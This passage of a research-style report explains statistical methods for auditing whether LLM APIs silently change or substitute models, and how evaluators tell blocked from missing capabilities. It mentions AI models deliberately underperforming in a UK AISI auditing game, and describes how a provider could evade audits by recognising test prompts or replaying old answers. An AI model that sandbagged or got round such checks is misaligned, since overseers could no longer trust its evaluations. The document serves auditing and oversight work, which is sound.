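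Testers usually answer this by calculating a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets come from the same distribution. A tester who raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will get a false alarm in about 5% of tests on an unchanged system. The *power* of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when the system has changed.

The source of the reference sample determines what the test can establish. With a sample from published weights, the test can show whether a reseller's version behaves like the original, and with one taken from the same API last month, it can show whether anything has changed since.

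### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole answers with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 · E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, z and z′ are two new answers, and E is the average over all such pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are. The version that worked best counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. If nothing has changed, a new answer should resemble a reference answer as much as two reference answers resemble each other, so the MMD should be close to zero.

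Suppose the prompt asks for a three-word description of a place, and each word is one token.

| Reference answers | New answers |
|---|---|
| a quiet town | the old town |
| a quiet city | the old port |
| a small town | the small town |

On average, two reference answers match in 1.67 positions, as do two new answers, but a reference answer and a new one match in only 0.56. The MMD is 1.67 + 1.67 − 2 × 0.56, or about 2.22.

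A permutation test shows whether an MMD of 2.22 is unusually large. It divides the six answers into two groups of three in each of the ten possible ways and recalculates the MMD each time. The original division gives the highest value, and the next highest is 0.56. The p-value is therefore 1 in 10, which is the lowest that six answers can give but still too high for an alarm. With ten answers on each side there are 92,378 possible divisions, so a real difference can produce a much smaller p-value. Software tries a random selection of the divisions when there are that many.

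Gao and colleagues tested the method by having models continue 25 Wikipedia extracts for up to 50 tokens. With 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and computing time, and watermarking, which adjusts token probabilities so that software can later recognise the text. The test was much weaker against the mildest quantization, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

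They also fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3 8B, on 1,000 examples. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia extracts. A developer may only want to change how a model answers questions about malware, but ordinary fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model also uses for everything else. Safety training may therefore be detectable even with prompts that have nothing to do with safety.

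In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one provider's version of one model. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's versions failed every test. Its Llama-3 8B outputs were about as far from those of Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were, and they varied less for a given prompt. A provider could cause this by running the original weights with different sampling settings, so a large distance doesn't prove that the model is different.

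Each audit cost less than $1. Together AI passed every test, although it disclosed using quantization. Only one other provider disclosed relevant changes. Liang co-founded Together AI and declared the connection in the paper.

### Ranking answers against a local copy

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API answer per prompt, but also a local copy of the model. The local model writes 100 answers to the same prompt, then scores them and the API's answer. For each token in an answer, it ranks its vocabulary from the most to the least probable at that point. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so unusual wording gets a high score.

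The tester then calculates r, the share of local answers that score lower than the API's answer, and breaks ties at random. If the API runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it runs a model with different habits, the values of r tend to bunch together. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how unevenly they are spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

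Here n is the number of prompts and r(i) is the i-th smallest value. With four prompts, values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are spread nearly evenly and give a statistic of 0.02. Values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, because each of the API's answers is less likely under the local model than most of the local model's own answers.

The method needs a local copy of the model both to write the comparison answers and to rank the tokens, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT-6. Zhu and colleagues tested it on open models, using 100 ordinary user prompts per test. They gave two models hidden system prompts that encouraged harmful answers and varied the share of requests that included these prompts. The test's average power across all shares from zero to 100% was 86 to 90%. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, but failed to detect 8-bit quantization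 of two of the three models they tried.

### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return log probabilities for the most likely next tokens as well as the chosen token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found this feature on 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Their test repeatedly sends the letter "x" and requests one token in return.

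The reported values fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, partly because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. The tester therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests and calculates

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ is the average for token i in the reference sample, bᵢ is its average in the new sample, and n is the number of different tokens in the two samples. If a token is missing from one of the API's lists, the tester uses the lowest value in that list. A permutation test then provides the p-value.

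Comparing a token's reported log probability takes far fewer requests than counting how often the token appears. Suppose a training step raises one token's probability from 30% to 30.6%. A tester counting appearances would need about 90,000 answers on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The same change raises the token's log probability by about 0.02. If the reported value normally fluctuates by about that much, 16 requests on each side are enough.

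Chauvin and colleagues created 290 altered versions of five small open models to measure how sensitive log probability tracking was. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, even though the example was unrelated to the letter "x". They summarised accuracy as the probability that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Log probability tracking reached 0.92 and Model Equality Testing 0.67. At GPT-4.1 prices, monitoring one model hourly would cost $0.14 a year with log probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

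Adapters were much harder to detect. In one small model, a step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. A safety adapter trained only briefly might therefore be undetectable, even if the developer merges it into the weights.

For more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour. At a 5% false-alarm rate, hourly tests on one unchanged endpoint would produce about 438 false alarms a year, so the team counted a change only if the score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models and none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

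These changes are only suspected, because no provider confirmed one. The researchers contacted four providers. Two did not reply, and the other two declined to give details, though one of them said it made changes regularly.

### Prompts with nearly tied answers

Most APIs do not report log probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called B3IT. It uses prompts, called *border inputs*, on which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token.

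When only two tokens have a realistic chance, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the first token's lead in the model's raw scores and T is the temperature. If the tokens are tied, d is 0 and each has a 50% chance. Suppose a tiny change to the weights gives the first token a lead of 0.01. At temperature 1, its chance rises to only 50.25%. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%. On an ordinary prompt, where one token might already lead by 2, the software picks that token almost every time at these low temperatures, both before and after the change.

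Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change in almost any direction grows without limit if the top tokens are tied, and shrinks to zero if they are not. Rounding and small fluctuations in the computation produce many exact ties in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then chooses five of them and collects 50 reference answers to each. A later check needs only three new answers per prompt, or 15 in total. Three answers to one prompt would not be enough, because when two tokens are equally likely, the same one comes up three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of that happening on all five prompts is about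 1 in 1,000.

In tests on nine open models, this method scored 0.9 on the same accuracy measure and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest other text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. B3IT costs more than log probability tracking but works on more APIs. Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints and found them on 78%. The search failed on two others because the API hid the model's reasoning, so the tester could not see the model's first token.

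They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for an older Mistral model to a newer, larger one. This match is the best confirmation so far that such a test can detect a replaced model on a commercial service.

### Fingerprints from very short answers

When asked to pick a number at random, a language model tends to pick some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* to check relays, which are services that resell access to other companies' models. They ask five questions of this kind, with numbers, letters or colours as the options. The shares of each answer form the model's *fingerprint*.

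For each question, the tester compares the relay's counts with those from the official API:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The expected counts assume that both services give each answer at the same rate. Suppose the official model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers, and the relay picks it in 15 of 50. The combined share is 58.6%, so the expected count of 7s from the relay is about 29. Over all four counts (7 or another number, from each service), χ² is about 17.7. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about three times in 100,000.

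A reference fingerprint requires 5,000 requests, and each later audit requires 250. For the four models in the cost analysis, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. Miao and colleagues tested 16 recent models, including the closed models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and substituted each one for every other. The test clearly separated genuine models from substitutes, even when both came from the same family. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), which Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) cite in *API-TAIL*, builds fingerprints from the distribution of a single output token.

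Fingerprints can also help identify a substitute model and estimate how often it answers. If the official model answers "7" 60% of the time, a known fallback model 20% of the time, and the service 50% of the time, the fallback model is probably answering about a quarter of the requests. In simulations, this method identified full substitutes accurately, and its estimates of mixed traffic became more precise with more requests. It can identify only models whose fingerprints the tester already has, and it assumes that the service uses the fallback equally often for every question, which would not be true of a safety fallback that reacts to the topic.

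### Allowing for honest differences

Providers can run the same model at a different temperature, with a repetition penalty or with a default system prompt. A sensitive test can wrongly flag any of these changes as a different model. Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies designed API-TAIL to allow for them.

It uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is:

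z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t (the negative of its log probability), Hₜ is the average surprise there under the model's probabilities, and σₜ² is the variance. The software finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch average about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a threshold for this count, the tester runs the local model with 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings, finds for each a count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, and uses the highest of these.

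Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 apparently honest endpoints for two open models. The test's false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% on any of them. They also simulated services that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 such cases. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

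Under the same rules for legitimate variation, adapted versions of the rank test and Model Equality Testing had no power against the main substitutes. This comparison comes from the developers of the rival method, but it illustrates how a threshold high enough to allow every legitimate setting can also allow the change the tester is looking for.

API-TAIL also has trouble distinguishing closely related models. When the previous release of the audited Qwen model answered 10% of requests, the test's power with 200 requests ranged from 0 to 69%, depending on the host and request type. A model that differs only by additional safety training may be even closer to the original. Retraining also affects every answer, and API-TAIL is designed to adjust for shifts across the whole batch. It is therefore better suited to catching a reseller that secretly mixes in a cheaper model than to detecting light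 retraining by a developer.

### Possible causes of a positive result

A positive result on ordinary prompts shows that the system's output has changed, but not why. Zhu and colleagues detected new system prompts, which did not change the weights. API-TAIL also flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt. It did so in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with longer ones. In three incidents in 2025, the version of Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt. An observer whose test detected one of these changes could easily have thought that xAI had retrained the model.

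Quantization changes the stored weights, but providers normally use it to cut costs rather than improve safety. It can also be hard to detect, as the 8-bit results show, so a positive test is not good evidence of quantization either.

Hardware and server software can also shift outputs. Zhu and colleagues ran three models on two different Nvidia processors, and the rank test raised alarms in 6 to 9% of trials, close to its normal 5% false-alarm rate. New hardware alone may not trigger a fairly coarse test like this one, but it is more likely to trigger a more sensitive test. Software faults can have larger effects. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at the peak.

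Even a missing space can cause an alarm. One provider left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted the rest of the text by one character, and Model Equality Testing flagged the provider in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the provider in only 21% of trials.

A positive result can still rule out some explanations. A new classifier that only blocks requests about malware should not affect how the model continues a Wikipedia article or picks a random number. If those outputs have changed, the cause is something broader, such as a change to the weights, the system prompt or the way the provider runs the model. That change could be unrelated to the safety announcement.

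### Changes that ordinary prompts miss

Test prompts may never trigger a safeguard that acts only on certain topics. The prompt "x", for example, would presumably never have triggered the silent safeguard on Fable 5 in June 2026, which affected about 0.03% of traffic. A tester who drew 250 prompts at random from that traffic would have had only a 7% chance of triggering it even once, and one weakened answer among 250 would not have produced an alarm anyway.

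Zhu and colleagues write this kind of selective service as

new output = (1 − q(x)) · reference model + q(x) · alternative

where q(x) is the probability that request x goes to the alternative. For a topic safeguard, q(x) is close to 1 on flagged requests and close to 0 on others. A test measures only the prompts it includes, so extra answers to neutral prompts do not help. The tester has to add prompts on the topic itself, and a difference there could still come from a classifier, a router or retraining.

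A negative result is more informative about broad changes to the model. Fine-tuning usually affects responses to unrelated prompts, and the most sensitive tests detect even a single fine-tuning step in small models. If such a test finds no change after an announcement, substantial retraining is less likely. The evidence is weaker for large commercial models, because the controlled experiments used models with no more than 9 billion parameters. The effects of adapters may also be too small to detect.

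The test also cannot detect a safeguard that the developer added before the tester collected the reference sample, because both samples reflect it.

### Providers that recognise the test

A provider could try to pass an audit by detecting the auditor's requests. Few customers send the letter "x" every hour and ask for one token, so the provider could send those requests to the original model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. It could also store old answers and repeat them. Chauvin and colleagues argue that such tricks risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

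A provider can also make a test more expensive, intentionally or not. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter. The one-token test still worked on OpenAI's own API.

The rank test uses real user questions and sends each only once, partly because this makes an audit harder to recognise. Zhu and colleagues have not tested the method against a provider that knows how it works and redirects the prompts most likely to reveal a substitute model.

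Miao and colleagues accept that a relay may recognise some of their questions, and combine the p-values in a way that gives most weight to the strongest evidence:

C = (1/J) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

Here J is the number of questions and pⱼ is the p-value for question j. Suppose a relay recognises four of the five questions and sends them to the real model, and each gives a p-value of 0.5. Those four add nothing to the sum. If the fifth has a p-value of 0.001, C is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005, so the test still raises an alarm. The method fails if the relay recognises all five questions and sends them to the real model.

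A reseller that charges for one model and runs another probably has a stronger motive to evade these tests than a developer that has publicly announced a safety measure. But a developer that wants to keep a safeguard silent also has a reason not to apply it to prompts that are likely to be tests.

### Testing closed models without their weights

Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights to use as a fixed reference, which rules out some tests and limits what the others can show.

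| Method | Source of the reference | Can outsiders use it on closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Published weights or an earlier sample | Yes, with an earlier sample |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Published weights | No |
| Log probability tracking | An earlier sample | Yes, if the API reports log probabilities |
| Border inputs (B3IT) | An earlier sample | Yes, if the first token is visible and the temperature can be very low |
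| Short-answer fingerprints | The official API | Yes |
| API-TAIL | Published weights | No |

Testers can expose a dishonest reseller by comparing its service with the official API, using the official version as the reference. If the developer changes the model everywhere at once, however, the two services will still match. To detect that change, testers need answers collected before the developer replaced the old version.

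When Fable 5 returned on July 1, 2026, Anthropic left open whether its weights had changed. Someone who had collected fingerprints before the June suspension could have repeated the questions in July. Matching fingerprints would have been evidence against a replacement model, but weaker evidence against light retraining, because Miao and colleagues tested their method on different models, not on one model before and after such retraining.

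Developers can make more exact checks possible. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests that compare distributions with checks that use the same random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. With the seed and a trusted copy of the model, a tester can compare a single answer token by token instead of collecting hundreds of answers. For a closed model, only the developer can provide that copy or arrange either this check or hardware-based proof of which model ran.

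## Testing whether a capability is missing or only blocked

Statistical tests can show that a system's answers have changed, but not whether the model can still do a given task. Testers can set the task and score the result, but a low score can have several causes. For example, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's offensive hacking tasks with blocking on. The same weights, tested without safeguards as Mythos 5, produced a working Firefox exploit in 221 of 250 attempts.

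Outsiders can often tell whether a capability is missing or blocked without trying to get past any safeguard. They need to record how each task failed, then choose comparisons that would give different results in the two cases.

### Scoring blocked answers

A task can end in a correct answer, a wrong answer, a refusal by the model, a block, or an answer from a fallback model. If a benchmark reports only the share of correct answers, readers can't tell a block from a mistake, or the tested model's correct answers from the fallback model's.

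Suppose a classifier flags a share b of the tasks. The main model gets a share a of the other tasks right, and the fallback model gets a share s of the flagged tasks right. An evaluator could then report any of three scores:

blocks counted as failures = (1 − b)a

fallback answers included = (1 − b)a + bs

unflagged tasks only = a

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page from a company that tests AI models, gives scores with and without fallback to Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. It also gives the number of tasks that involved fallback, so readers can calculate the score on the remaining tasks.

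| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 267 | 262 |
| Tasks with fallback | 23 | 195 |
| Score with fallback answers included | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Score with fallback tasks counted as failures | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Score on tasks Fable completed alone | 86.5% | 41.8% |

Fable's score on SRE Bench could be 11%, 23% or 42%. A customer who has turned off fallback gets roughly 11%, and a customer who uses it gets 23%. The 42% figure is closest to a measure of Fable's own skill, but it covers only the 67 tasks that the classifiers let through, which may have been easier than the other 195.

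Testers can allow for this by running other models on the same unflagged tasks. Evaluators did so for Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5 on the same tasks. It passed only 17.6% of the tasks in which its safeguards brought in Opus. Claude Code recorded each switch in a log rather than in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two groups.

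The choice of score had a much larger effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% with fallback to Opus 4.8, but 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. The lower score moved Fable from second place to 94th. R&D World reports that Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test. If Fable was as accurate as Mythos on the questions that reached it, the classifiers must have blocked about 41% of the questions, and Opus then answered about 92% of those correctly. The drop to 94th place is therefore good evidence of broad blocking but very little evidence about Fable's knowledge of science.

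Fallback can also affect benchmarks that don't focus on a restricted subject. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists MMLU Pro, a broad set of exam questions, among the tests that fallback mainly affected. Fable ranked first on that test, partly with answers from Opus.

Artificial Analysis (2026), another company that ranks models, recorded fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its main index and 9% of those in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Fable scored 53% on the exam, over 7 points more than Opus 4.8. Opus answered the flagged questions in both cases, so Fable's lead must come almost entirely from the other 91%. The overall scores therefore slightly understate Fable's lead on the questions it answered itself.

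Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens for Fable 5.1. This is a share of tokens rather than tasks, so it does not show that the classifiers intervened half as often as before. Separate counts of correct answers, mistakes, model refusals, blocks and fallback answers would let readers make the comparison.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

A model can have a skill and still give an answer that is marked wrong, even when no safeguard intervenes. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its first prime-number test contained only primes, which is largely why Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that nobody had shown a loss of capability.

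Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about what a coin toss would achieve. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite. The prompt told the model to think step by step, which raised the March version's accuracy by 24 points but made almost no difference in June. The June version stopped showing its steps, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

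This result seems to conflict with Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that the March version almost always guessed "prime", but the two teams used different composite numbers. Kapoor and Narayanan used only products of two primes above 30, so that the model could not take shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95% of composite numbers have a factor below 30. The March version could recognise at least some of these easy cases, such as 16,450, which is even.

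The March version had some skill at the task that the June version did not display, but it is unclear whether the June version had lost that skill. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability, but their essay gives no such prompt for prime numbers. A prompt that raised the June version's accuracy to the March level would have shown that it still had the skill.

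The programming results are easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues gave both versions 50 easy exercises from the website LeetCode and submitted each reply exactly as the model wrote it. The share that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, probably so that it would display neatly in a chat window. Once the researchers removed text that wasn't code, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%. The model's programming had improved, even though the score for its unedited replies fell. The formatting was still a problem for customers whose software expected only code.

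GPT-4 also directly answered fewer of the study's 100 sensitive questions in June (5%) than in March (21%). Chen and colleagues thought that OpenAI had probably added "a stronger safety layer". But refusal training could have produced the same figures, and they did not test which explanation was correct.

### Harmless tasks that need the same skill

Suppose a model stops writing exploits after an update. Writing exploits and fixing ordinary bugs require much of the same understanding of how programs fail. The model should therefore fix bugs as well as before if the update only narrowly blocked exploit requests, but usually worse if the update removed the underlying skill.

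To use this method, a tester selects harmless tasks that depend on the skill and runs them before and after the change, with blocks counted separately. The tester also needs some unrelated tasks, to check that the model has not become weaker in general. The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Requests in the restricted area | Harmless tasks that need the same skill |
|---|---|---|
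| Narrow block | Blocked | Same scores |
| Broad block | Blocked | Many blocks, same scores on the rest |
| Loss of the underlying skill | Wrong or weak answers | Usually lower scores |
| Training aimed at one narrow topic | Refusals, or wrong or weak answers | Nearly the same scores |

Mercor, which runs the APEX family of benchmarks, tested Fable 5 in June 2026 and again after it returned in July with the new cyber classifier. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the score for diagnosing faults from a running system's records fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score for integration tasks fell only from 61.3% to 59.3%, and results on professional-services work barely changed.

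Mercor says the returning model "seems to struggle with diagnosis", and the new classifier is a better explanation for this than a lost skill. Anthropic had warned that the classifier would flag more harmless debugging, and Opus 4.8, which takes over flagged requests, scored lower on Mercor's software benchmark. A generally weaker model would probably also have done worse at professional-services work. But Mercor doesn't report how many debugging tasks went to Opus, so readers can't calculate Fable's score on the tasks it completed alone. If that score had stayed near 70%, it would have been strong evidence that the skill was intact.

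LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* gives a more detailed example, from 10,552 test runs on the company's biology benchmarks. The system almost always refused work on pathogens, and it answered only 7 of 100 tasks on a benchmark about developing treatments. It also refused many less obviously risky tasks, such as assessing how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. Yet it never refused a task about model organisms, which are species that biologists commonly study, such as zebrafish and mice.

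Where Fable 5.1 did answer, it avoided several mistakes that Opus 5 made. For example, one task was to count the large differences in a person's DNA, with a cutoff of 50 base pairs (the units of DNA). The analysis tool used a cutoff of 20 by default. Fable changed it to 50, but Opus did not. This kind of reasoning would be surprising in a model that had lost its general skill in biology. However, LatchBio selected these examples by hand, and it acknowledges that a numerical comparison is difficult because Fable attempted fewer tasks and the tasks differed in difficulty.

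If a model stops partway through a task, a tester can also read its unfinished work and judge whether it was on the right track. Competent work suggests that a safeguard interrupted the model, although the model might still have failed at a later step. On LatchBio's biosecurity tests, most refusals came almost immediately, but on the other benchmarks, most came after the analysis had begun, typically after about 1,900 tokens of output and four commands.

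A broad classifier makes the method much harder to use. In the small exam-question study of Fable 5, every high-school biology question set off the safeguards, so those questions could not be used to measure the model's knowledge. The tester can move to tasks further from the restricted area, but those tasks usually depend less on the skill being tested.

Narrow training causes the opposite problem, because performance on harmless tasks may not change even though the developer has altered the weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) demonstrated this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of reasoning, then repeated the training with 30 extra examples that answered questions about Taiwan with stock Chinese government positions. The second version censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It scored 81.2% on a mathematics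 test, compared with 84.6% for the first version, and scored slightly higher than the first version on graduate-level science.

A tester who used only mathematics and science questions would have found almost no sign of this training. A wider set of tests might have exposed it, because the model also censored more of its answers on other Chinese political topics and sometimes skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions. The training suppressed answers rather than removing knowledge. Developers can also remove knowledge narrowly, as O'Brien and colleagues did by filtering biology from pretraining data without visible damage to unrelated abilities. For an open model, a fine-tuning recovery test can help distinguish suppressed from missing knowledge.

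### Comparing surfaces and access tiers

If a model fails a task in one product and completes it in another, the failure probably comes from something outside the model. Fable and Mythos are unusually well suited to this comparison because they have the same weights. R&D World reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Safety refusals occurred in 20.9% of Fable's attempts.

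R&D World attributes the whole gap to these refusals, and the figures allow a rough check. If every refused attempt had counted as a failure, Fable could have scored at most 79.1%. It scored higher, so another model must have completed some of them. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the full test. If it had done equally well on the flagged attempts, Fable's total would have been about 86.9%. The actual score was 2.6 points lower, which could be due to chance, to the flagged tasks being harder for Opus, or to problems caused by switching models mid-task.

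Most outsiders can't use Mythos, but they can compare the surfaces open to them. LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 in two harnesses, the programs that give a model its tasks and tools. On one benchmark, the system refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. The tasks were the same, so the additional refusals in Pi are poor evidence that Fable couldn't do them. LatchBio does not explain the gap. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on all the benchmarks unrelated to biosecurity, so Claude Code was not simply the more lenient harness.

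A harness can also affect how well a model performs when nothing blocks it. Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 74.6% to 82.7% when Anthropic changed harnesses, an increase more than twice the gap between Fable and Mythos. A tester who compares two surfaces with different tools or instructions could easily mistake this effect for a safeguard. The tester should therefore use the same harness where possible, and otherwise run a few models with known weights in both harnesses.

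The comparison also works only if the surfaces run the same model. Chen and colleagues named ChatGPT in their title, but they tested date-stamped versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, and the app could have used another version or different instructions. A vetted customer may also receive a separately trained model, as may be the case with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Testers can check by comparing the model names in the response data and running a short-answer fingerprint on each surface. They should also test both surfaces on the same day, since the developer can adjust a classifier at any time.

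The terms of use can prevent a comparison. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps some of its reasoning puzzles secret so that developers can't train on them. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have kept those puzzles on the company's servers.

### DeepSeek R1 with and without the app

Testers can run their own copy of a model with published weights and compare its answers with those from the developer's app. If the app refuses a question that the local copy answers, the restriction is probably in the app. If both refuse, the cause is probably in the weights.

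The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and users soon found that its chatbot refused questions about Chinese politics. Naseh and colleagues report that the restriction is also present in the weights released for local use. They describe R1 as the first known model to censor topics specific to its developer even when people run it locally.

The team collected questions on 96 sensitive subjects from Twitter, Reddit and an AI model. They discarded any that three other models flagged as harmful, then kept about 10,030 that R1 censored, so R1's censorship rate on this set is 100% by design. To get a better estimate, the team generated 30 new questions on each subject without selecting them this way. R1 censored every question on 66 of the 96 subjects, and 67% of those on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign of 1958 to 1962.

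R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but when it censored a question, it left the reasoning empty. In 97.3% of the cases in the main set, it then gave a stock statement favourable to China, and in the rest it refused. Training can produce stock wording, as it did in R1, although someone who saw the same wording repeatedly in the app might reasonably have suspected a filter with a fixed message.

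The study also offers evidence about whether R1 lacks the information or only withholds it. The team translated the main set of questions, and R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. R1 is unlikely to have learned these facts only in Farsi, so its weights probably contain the information for many of the questions. However, another AI model judged whether each answer was censored, and an uncensored answer could still be wrong.

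This kind of comparison can be very misleading if the local copy is a different model. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with names such as "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B", which it made by training other companies' open models on R1's output. They are much easier to run on ordinary hardware, but they censored no more than 0.3% of the questions in the main set. A tester who compared one of them with the app would wrongly attribute almost all of R1's censorship to the app.

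Even a tester with the full R1 has to check that the app still runs that version, since a company can update its app without publishing new weights. If the company also offers the model through an API, the tester can use the rank-based test to compare the API's answers with the local copy's. The prompts should be neutral, because a political filter could change the answers to sensitive prompts even if the weights were identical.

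## What evaluators can learn with the developer's cooperation

Anyone can compare DeepSeek R1 with its app because DeepSeek published the weights. For closed models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra, only the developer can remove the outer safeguards, supply a differently trained version or share its records. Developers now do some of this for government institutes and a few independent groups, and everyone else depends on what those evaluators publish.

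### What each kind of access settles

The simplest way for a developer to cooperate is to switch off the classifiers. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for example, an evaluator could then resend the 28 prompts that the filter blocked and count how many the model refuses without it. If the model refuses 20 of them, the filter changed the outcome for only eight.

A model without classifiers may still refuse. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic ran cyber evaluations in 2026 without the usual classifiers and monitoring, but that the models still had their safety training. To learn whether a model could do a task it refuses, the evaluator needs a variant trained without refusals, like the helpful-only version of Opus 5. Suppose the public product declines a task. The two tests together separate the likely explanations:

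| Public model, classifiers off | Variant without refusals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | Completes it | A block outside the model |
| Refuses | Completes it | Refusal training or instructions |
| Tries and fails | Tries and fails | The skill is missing, or the test did not bring it out |
| Refuses | Tries and fails | The model declines a task it probably can't do |

The variant has different weights from the public model, so a small difference in skill between them is weak evidence about either.

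When a model tries a task and fails, evaluators with fine-tuning access can test whether training recovers the ability. The developer can run the training on its own servers, so the weights need not leave the company. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested ten ways of detecting models that deliberately perform below their ability. The study was an auditing game, in which one team prepared the models and another had to identify the underperformers. Tests that used only the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Training on a single correct example consistently restored the underperformers' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been holding back.

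Fine-tuning can also show that a safeguard is weaker than it looks. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the pretraining data of open protein models was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. An evaluator who only queried the models would have missed this weakness. The finding is less encouraging than the *Deep Ignorance* results for language models.

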